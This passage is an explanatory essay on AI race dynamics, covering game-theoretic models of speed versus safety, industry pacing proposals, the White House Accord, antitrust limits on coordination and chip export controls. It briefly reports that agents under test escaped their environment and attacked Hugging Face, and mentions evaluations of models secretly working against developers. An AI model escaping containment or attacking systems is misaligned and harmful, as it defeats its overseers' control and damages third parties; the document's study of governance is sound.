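In the 2013 model, safety lowers a team's score. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead has each firm divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

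They also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI. With more firms than that, so much of the industry's money goes into speed that reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner. The firms still race because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they might as well try to win, as Dziuda explained in an account of the paper by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026).

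Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well and nothing to the losers, and that every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the expected value of winning is 80 − 60, or 20. At 30%, it is 70 − 90, or −20. But a firm that lets a rival win at 30% can expect −90, so it still prefers to win. A firm with no rivals could stop and get 0. In this example, the expected value of winning turns negative once the chance of catastrophe passes 25%, and the critical number is the number of firms needed to push the risk that high.

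This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about AGI while spending billions to build it. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita thinks firms may support regulation because rules that bind everyone would relieve the pressure to keep up with competitors. That makes their calls for regulation more credible, though it doesn't show that the industry has passed the critical number.

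Gan's main model gives an idea of how large these effects could be. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. In this version extra laboratories don't add danger just by existing, so any increase in risk comes from competition:

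| Laboratories | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number, under one common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The risk rises with the number of laboratories because each one counts only its own share of the danger it causes, and because with each addition it has one more rival whose chance of winning it can take. Most of the increase comes early, with a third laboratory adding 22 percentage points and a fourth only six. The fourth pushes all the laboratories to the 95% limit, but this shortens the period by only 3.4 months, and a fifth can't push them any further.

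These figures are not forecasts. The row for three laboratories is an input based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan started from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule reduced it to 3.8%. If the starting figure is below about 12%, the model can't explain why three laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, and surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the risk from AI.

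*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown limit. The danger arises once there are two competitors, but adding more makes the group less reckless. A year later, Polborn and two other economists found the opposite with a different set-up. Results across the models are much more consistent about two projects being more dangerous than one than about whether five are more dangerous than three.

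### When mergers, promises or a public project help

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that reducing the number of firms can make AGI safer. The benefit depends partly on what happens to the industry's resources. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it also makes AGI safer because firms spend some of the extra money on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. Restricting chips could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which would also give a few firms a lot of power.

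In the same model, if a firm credibly commits to going more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. Gan finds a much weaker response. If one of three laboratories cuts its capability research to the jointly optimal level, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring. Smaller cuts may have no effect on rivals, or may even make them speed up, depending on how large the prize is. A joint pledge wouldn't hold in Gan's model without enforcement, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it.

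The third remedy would increase the number of projects by having a government start its own AGI project and run it more cautiously than a private firm would. According to UChicago Harris, this could provide a safer way to reach AGI and lead private competitors to take more care. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that such policies help in some circumstances. The project would have to stay cautious even while it was behind, which may be difficult for a government that believes whoever wins the AI race wins everything.

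### An experiment with paired races

Almost all the evidence on racing and safety is theoretical. One exception is an online experiment from July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which paired participants as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, or the players split the prize if they were level.

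Unsafe choices put only players who won or tied at risk of losing all their earnings from the race. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had played unsafe in every round, and half that for a player who had done so in half the rounds.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose unsafe development significantly less often than those facing 60%. (The researchers added the 10% group later.) Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The first result also fits the models poorly, because in a simplified version of the game the equilibrium changes from unsafe play at 60% to safe but conditional play at 90%. Real players showed no such clear shift, although the most common rate of unsafe play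 was lower at 90%.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to follow their opponents. For a player who had just played safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often, but despite the paper's title, this evidence is weaker. The estimate was barely significant in one full version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it was in the opposite direction for players whose own last move had been unsafe. These analyses were exploratory, so another experiment would need to confirm the patterns.

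Each race in the experiment had only two players, so the results can't show whether more competitors would have made them more reckless. A player's unsafe choices also put only their own earnings at risk, whereas a shared catastrophe is central to the models.

### One winner and a fixed price for safety

In most of these models, a single winner gets the main prize. That fits AGI only if being first brings a lasting advantage, but followers can currently copy much of a leader's progress within months. A smaller advantage makes racing less attractive. In Gan's model, halving the effect of an early arrival on the chance of winning lowers the risk with three laboratories from 75% to 49%.

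Firms could also agree in advance to share the prize. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any extreme profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* applies it to the 2013 model and finds that, if no firm is clearly ahead yet, sharing can in theory make every firm completely safe and better off. The first formula above shows roughly why. With five teams, µ at 1 and no information, full safety requires e to be 0.2 or less, so losing to a safe rival must be worth at least 80% as much as winning. Firms would have to share a lot and trust each other to pay.

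The models are too optimistic because they assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, the overall risk rose. Each side benefited less from its own caution, so it had less reason to be careful. Some weaker competitors took more care because their choices now mattered even if they lost, but this effect was smaller.

The models also use a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. In practice, some safety work helps a firm compete, since customers want an AI model that reliably follows instructions. Safety research may also become more productive, but laboratories in Gan's model respond by racing faster, which cancels about 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. In the same model, requiring every laboratory to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5% reduces the risk only from 75% to 54%, because laboratories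 take the extra computing power from serving customers and increase their capability research.

Nobody in these models learns from an accident either, because teams choose their precautions only once or a disaster ends the game. A real accident that fell short of catastrophe could convince developers that the danger was greater than they had thought. Whether that would slow them down depends on what happens to whoever comes second. Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up when, under the usual theory of investment, a very uncertain outcome is a reason to wait. In a version of this work called *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner takes nearly everything and the follower expects to be ruined. The size of the catastrophic risk then has no effect on the decision to race, so even a frightening accident would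 not change that decision. If second place were tolerable, greater fear should make restraint more attractive.

### Competition that rewards safety

Dario Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". When customers, regulators or potential employees prefer a company because of a safety practice they can see, its rivals copy the practice so that they don't look worse. In September 2023, for example, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. Competition may have encouraged them, but governments were asking for such policies at the same time. A company that writes its own policy can also weaken it.

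The race models leave this mechanism out, but it is easy to add to the 2013 one. Suppose that each team receives a reward of b times its safety level whether it wins or not. Cutting corners now costs it that reward as well, and with no information the equilibrium becomes

s = (µ/e)·(1/n + b)

again up to 1. With five teams, µ and e both at 1, and b at 0.3, the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 50%. The reward also limits the harm from extra competitors. Without it, the risk approaches 100% as the number of teams grows, but with it the risk never exceeds 70%. More teams are still more dangerous than fewer, though, and the reward works only for safety that outsiders can observe. A company could collect most of it by publicising cheap precautions and skipping the expensive ones.

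Rivals may also hold back even if they gain nothing from being trusted. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm's profits rise at a rate α as its own AI improves and fall at a rate β as its rival's improves. A firm can develop at a speed of at most 1, and safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

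The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which the model summarises as an effective hazard rate. If this rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both are equilibria, because each firm will pace itself if it expects the other to and race if it expects a race. Both firms do better by pacing in this range, so an agreement could work just by changing their expectations, without enforcement.

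This contradicts the view that a firm must never slow down while it has a rival, at least for two firms that can see each other's progress. It doesn't show that five firms could do the same. Secrecy also makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the 2013 model, by contrast, secrecy usually makes the race safer, since the teams choose only once and can't react to what they learn. Real developers can react, but a developer that relied on its rival's published models could notice a broken promise months too late.

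## Agreements among the companies

Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can pace themselves without enforcement because they see each other's progress. AI companies know much less about each other. To reach an agreement, they have to settle what each company promises, who checks, and what happens if one breaks its promise. They also have to allow for companies outside the agreement, which can use the delay to catch up.

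Better checking can make up for weaker punishment. Suppose a company would gain $1 billion by secretly starting a training run it had promised to postpone. If it has a 20% chance of getting caught, cheating is profitable unless exposure would cost it more than $5 billion. At an 80% chance, a cost of $1.25 billion is enough to deter it. Voluntary agreements impose no fines, so the cost has to come from employees leaving, customers losing trust or regulators taking an interest.

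### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

Most promises by AI companies concern how they build their models, but OpenAI's 2018 charter contains one that would reduce the number of projects. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions.

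OpenAI kept the charter when it restructured in 2025, and the promise was still on its website in August 2026. However, AGI has become less prominent in OpenAI's descriptions of itself. According to the blogger caput's *Their principles*, OpenAI mentioned AGI 12 times in the charter and only twice in the principles it published in 2026.

The promise would be hard to enforce, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is safe enough and close enough to AGI, and it would negotiate the details case by case. The trigger also works poorly in a close race. If the leading companies are only a few months apart and a rival is within two years of AGI, OpenAI probably is too, and each could argue that the other should help.

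In November 2026 OpenAI called for an industry in which many companies can succeed, rather than a race with one winner. A month earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

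If OpenAI ever kept the promise, there would be one fewer project at the frontier, but as with a merger, progress might not slow down.

### Calls for a slower pace

The proposals of 2026 were mainly about how fast AI should be developed. Scientific American reported that in June Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism", loosely modelled on nuclear arms control, to slow or pause AI development. All the leading laboratories would have to take part. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic would never have to keep a pledge with that condition, because at least one rival would always refuse.

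In July, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They didn't promise that their own companies would slow down, so the statement had no direct effect on the number, pace or direction of projects.

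The statement may still have made an agreement easier to reach. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a change in expectations can sometimes be enough to prevent a race.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a more specific plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that, in July, a swarm of agents OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them took part in the attack.

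Under Amodei's plan, outsiders would confirm that companies had taken enough time to align and safeguard their models. He set out three steps:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

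Only the second step would directly slow the companies down. Holland & Knight list three things the companies could agree to limit in that step: the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. A limit on computing power would mainly affect the pace of research, while the other two limits could also change its direction by making some methods harder to pursue.

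Amodei thinks that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Now that researchers can study such behaviour directly, he expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. This prediction depends on safety researchers using the time well, which the companies have not tested.

### A waiting period for new models

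In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei moved from voluntary coordination to proposing legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a company couldn't use a new frontier model to make future models more capable, though safety work would be exempt. Amodei wants Congress to set it at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

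An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each model with the help of its latest one, and works half as fast with the previous one. If it waits 14 days before using its latest model, it does only seven days' worth of work in that time, so the next model arrives seven days late, a delay of about 6%. A wait of 60 to 90 days makes the next model 30 to 45 days late, or 25% to 38%.

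These percentages are probably too high for now. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as they would without it. The gain from replacing one model with the next is presumably smaller than the gain from having AI help at all.

The waiting period would matter much more if AI could build its own successor without people, which Amodei says today's models can't do. If each model needed only one day to build the next, a 14-day wait would allow about 24 generations a year, and waits of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. Anthropic's rule therefore does little to slow today's research but would limit the speed of research that AI did without people. The rule also shifts research slightly toward safety, since Anthropic's researchers can use the newest model for safety work before they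 can use it for capabilities work. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety.

### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI's proposal, also from November, would limit how intelligent AI may be relative to people, instead of how soon it can help with research. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI thinks the main test should be whether people can still monitor the model.

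The threshold would be based on perplexity, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ, and on other evaluations. The companies would have to agree on a common test of perplexity. They would also have to agree on what counts as adequate monitoring, and OpenAI accepts that this will take some judgment.

Such limits would slow only the companies that reached a threshold before their safeguards were ready. The proposal could also steer research towards models that are easier to monitor, because a company using a less transparent method might be unable to pass the threshold. It wouldn't directly reduce the number of projects.

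### The White House Accord

The agreement that most of the leading American companies have signed is much less ambitious. On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although Trump called it "morally binding".

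Each company agreed to monitor its own models, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single method of testing. The companies are supposed to meet regularly to work out standards.

According to the broadcaster CNA, the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. They will also "aim" for their board committees to meet by then to review compliance.

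These commitments do not affect how many projects there are or what they research. They could slow a company that stops to fix a problem, but a company whose controls work well can develop as fast as it likes.

### What evaluators can check

A pacing agreement would need people who can see when a company starts training and how it uses its newest models. Amodei therefore sees embedding evaluators in companies as the step that makes the other promises verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would also embed evaluators.

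OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyse models during training, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

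This access is useful, but less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

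The evaluators also face limits on what they can publish. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will produce two reports. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

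Anthropic has worked with METR since October, but thezvi thinks it has also stopped short of giving METR employee-like access, partly because full access would expose the company's intellectual property. METR still published a finding about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, which is close to the kind of information a pacing agreement would need. The four assignments at OpenAI are mostly about whether models are safe, so they wouldn't reveal much about whether the company was keeping to an agreed pace.

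### Promises and conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some of their work without waiting for an agreement. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training and work on its next Astra model, according to Holland & Knight. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, and it says this pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also delayed its stock market listing while the safety work continued.

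Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. Amodei said publicly that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He said the delay was not a response to an incident. Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones until it could detect misuse better.

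Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when it is ready to start. Still, there is some reason to believe the delay is real, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement could have had legal consequences. Securities law may therefore do more to keep the company honest than the pacing proposals do.

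The companies kept releasing models in the same months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a news article. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents.

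None of this breaks a promise, because Amodei's plan never called for companies to stop releasing models and the accord Google signed doesn't limit how fast the company works. It is weak evidence against the hope that rivals will slow down when one company does, since a model released in October may reflect work from the summer. Training schedules would be better evidence, but the companies keep them secret.

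### How long participants can wait

The members of an agreement can pause for L/g months before an outsider catches up, where L is their lead in months and g is the outsider's speed during the pause as a fraction of its usual speed. With an eight-month lead, they can pause for eight months if the outsider keeps its usual speed (g = 1) and for 16 months if its speed falls by half (g = 0.5).

The following figures, in months, are illustrative:

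| Lead over the outsider | Outsider at full speed | At three-quarters speed | At half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 10.7 | 16 |
| 12 | 12 | 16 | 24 |

Members who want to keep some of their lead have to resume earlier. If they start eight months ahead and want to stay three months ahead, they can wait at most five months at g = 1, or ten at g = 0.5.

Pacing lasts longer than a halt because the members keep making progress. If they continue at a fraction p of their usual speed, the outsider catches up after L/(g − p) months, or never if p is at least g. If L is 8, p is 0.25 and g is 1, that takes 10.7 months. By then the members are eight months behind their normal schedule, the same delay as a complete halt would cause. If g is 0.5, the outsider needs 32 months and the members end up 24 months behind schedule, compared with 16 for a halt. The actual benefit would be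 smaller, because the members would keep producing new models for the outsider to copy, which would raise g.

Nobody knows what g would be. At first a follower could keep copying existing models at nearly its usual speed, but it would slow down as it ran out of things to copy. Members could slow it sooner by holding back finished models as well as delaying training, but they would lose revenue.

The lead, L, depends on who joins the agreement. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is seldom more than six to 12 months. Even if he is right, the leading American companies could gain a useful amount of time by all agreeing to slow down together. A company acting alone has much less time. Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level, so L is about zero between them. When Anthropic delayed for six weeks, it accepted that it might fall behind, unless it had a better model in reserve.

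### Why an agreed slowdown could be illegal

Each company can slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law, but an agreement among competitors to slow down might break it. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have long treated agreements to restrict output as a standard example. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement the same way, because the companies would be agreeing to limit the quantity, quality or speed of what they produce.

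How a court classified the agreement would probably decide the case. If it found that the sole purpose was to restrict production, the agreement would be illegal *per se*, meaning the court wouldn't consider its benefits. If the restriction was part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight thinks companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research but each set its own development schedule.

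Safety is not a reliable defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. AI companies could argue that their case is different because the product itself might cause a catastrophe, but they would be asking a court to accept similar reasoning.

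The law leaves room for cooperation on safety. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the same approach could cover model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques. Joint testing may also be acceptable. Discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of innovation is legally much riskier.

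Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. But guidance and letters only describe how the agencies intend to act, and they don't stop a private company from suing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research, but Holland & Knight considers that protection only partial.

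Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The response was mostly hostile. The Indian Express reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver. OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, also thinks that legitimate safety and security work needs no exemption.

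Lehane and Kanter may disagree with Amodei less than it seems. They were talking about cooperation on safety, which most legal commentators think the law already permits. Amodei also wants companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and nobody has shown that current law permits that.

In November, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat firms that agree to slow down or coordinate new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would help. One thought the 1978 decision might prevent courts from weighing safety against harm to competition. At least one preferred an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

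A legal speed limit would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of an agreement with each other. That is an advantage of Amodei's November proposal over the second step of his September plan.

### Whether agreements shut out newcomers

Ferguson's deeper objection was that the companies were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, agreed and argued that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome too, but he may still be right. Antitrust experts know the pattern well, and one of the Chamber's respondents mentioned a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors.

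In Loury's model, a compliance cost deters more firms when entry is cheap. In the earlier example, 19 firms enter when the cost of entering is 5, but only 16 do if a rule adds a compliance cost of 1 for every firm. When the cost of entering is 30, two firms enter with or without the rule. Audits and risk reports would thus be a serious burden for small projects but would rarely deter a company that can afford to compete at the frontier. Lawmakers could avoid much of the harm by exempting small developers.

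The objection doesn't fit a voluntary slowdown very well. A company outside the agreement has no extra costs and gains time to catch up, so the agreement could even increase the number of frontier developers. The same is partly true of a waiting period that covers only models that advance the frontier, since a follower could still use its own models as soon as they were ready.

A capability limit that applied to everyone could protect the leaders' position at the front while making it less profitable. It would stop a newcomer from overtaking them with a better method, at least until the newcomer had satisfied whoever judged its safeguards. But it would also give followers a fixed target. As they reached it, the leaders would have more rivals with equally capable models and would probably have to lower their prices.

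Gomez's concern applies most clearly to the standards that the signatories of the White House Accord are supposed to develop together. Cohere did not sign the accord. If governments or large customers later insist on those standards, Cohere will have to comply with requirements that its competitors wrote and are best placed to meet.

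## Government controls, treaties and the historical record

A voluntary agreement doesn't bind companies that refuse to join. Governments can restrict those companies, even foreign ones, by controlling something that every project needs. Ideas and code spread too easily to control, but frontier training also takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

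### American chip controls, from rule to effect

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, tightened the restrictions and extended them to chips sold in third countries to companies headquartered in China.

Chinese developers responded by renting the best chips, which they couldn't buy. The 2023 rule didn't expressly mention computing power sold as a service, so a company could apparently pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its training on them. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for the chips fell in China and rose in nearby countries, until Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers.

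The US government was slow to react. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have required licences for most of the world, but in 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It was not replaced until November 2026. The Korea Times reported in *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) that, in the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

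The replacement took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later serves such customers. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' identities. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences for most purchases, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates.

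VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Suppose each chip can do 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, and 40% of those go to useful training. Together the chips would do about 2.3 × 10^24 useful operations in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would take the same chips more than two years. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments, but not enough in one place to train a frontier model.

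A company could perhaps rent 300 chips from each of several data centres. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share a workload, so this wouldn't help with one large training run, but it might help with work that divides easily, such as producing training data. The Korea Times also reported an exemption for systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Alibaba is an online retailer and ByteDance owns TikTok, so the rule's effect on them depends a lot on how officials separate those businesses from the companies' AI research.

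The legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the export office had advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and had asked Congress for a law to cover it. The House passed one in January 2026, but the Senate has not. A data centre that challenged the rule could use both facts in court.

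Smuggling is a more direct way around the controls. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is among those suspected of diverting chips to China.

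Even so, the controls have affected the pace of Chinese AI development. The top Chinese laboratories still have far less computing power than the American ones, and their models are probably further behind than they would be with free access to chips. Dozens of Chinese companies still develop models, so there is no sign that the controls have reduced the number of projects. They may have shifted research slightly toward methods that need less computing power.

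Chip export controls also give China a reason to stop depending on American suppliers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can legally buy, because China was trying to build its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States can use these controls for some time, though not indefinitely.

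### Reporting, licensing and inspection

Governments can also regulate domestic projects according to how much computation they use. This is a convenient test because developers can estimate the amount before training starts. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values the model learns) times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

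That is just above the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26. Neither law requires developers to get a licence before training. A licensing law would, so a government could refuse to let a project go ahead.

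Fixed thresholds become less useful as methods improve. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over two years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. Lawmakers can lower the threshold, but each reduction brings in more small projects.

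A government that suspects a developer of hiding a training run can inspect its data centres. Large ones are hard to hide. With servers and cooling, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw roughly 140 megawatts, which satellites and electricity companies would detect. A secret state programme on that scale would need a disguise, such as a military base with its own power station. But a few hundred chips use less than half a megawatt and would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

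Inspectors who find the chips may not be able to tell what they are being used for, since serving customers and training a new model can look alike from outside. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to check that the snapshots matched. Inspectors could check a sample of the chips. If 1% of the chips took part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). The method can't detect undeclared chips, so it also requires tracking chips from the factory onwards.

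### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that combines these tools. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped AI from becoming more capable until it was safe to continue. People could keep using existing AI applications.

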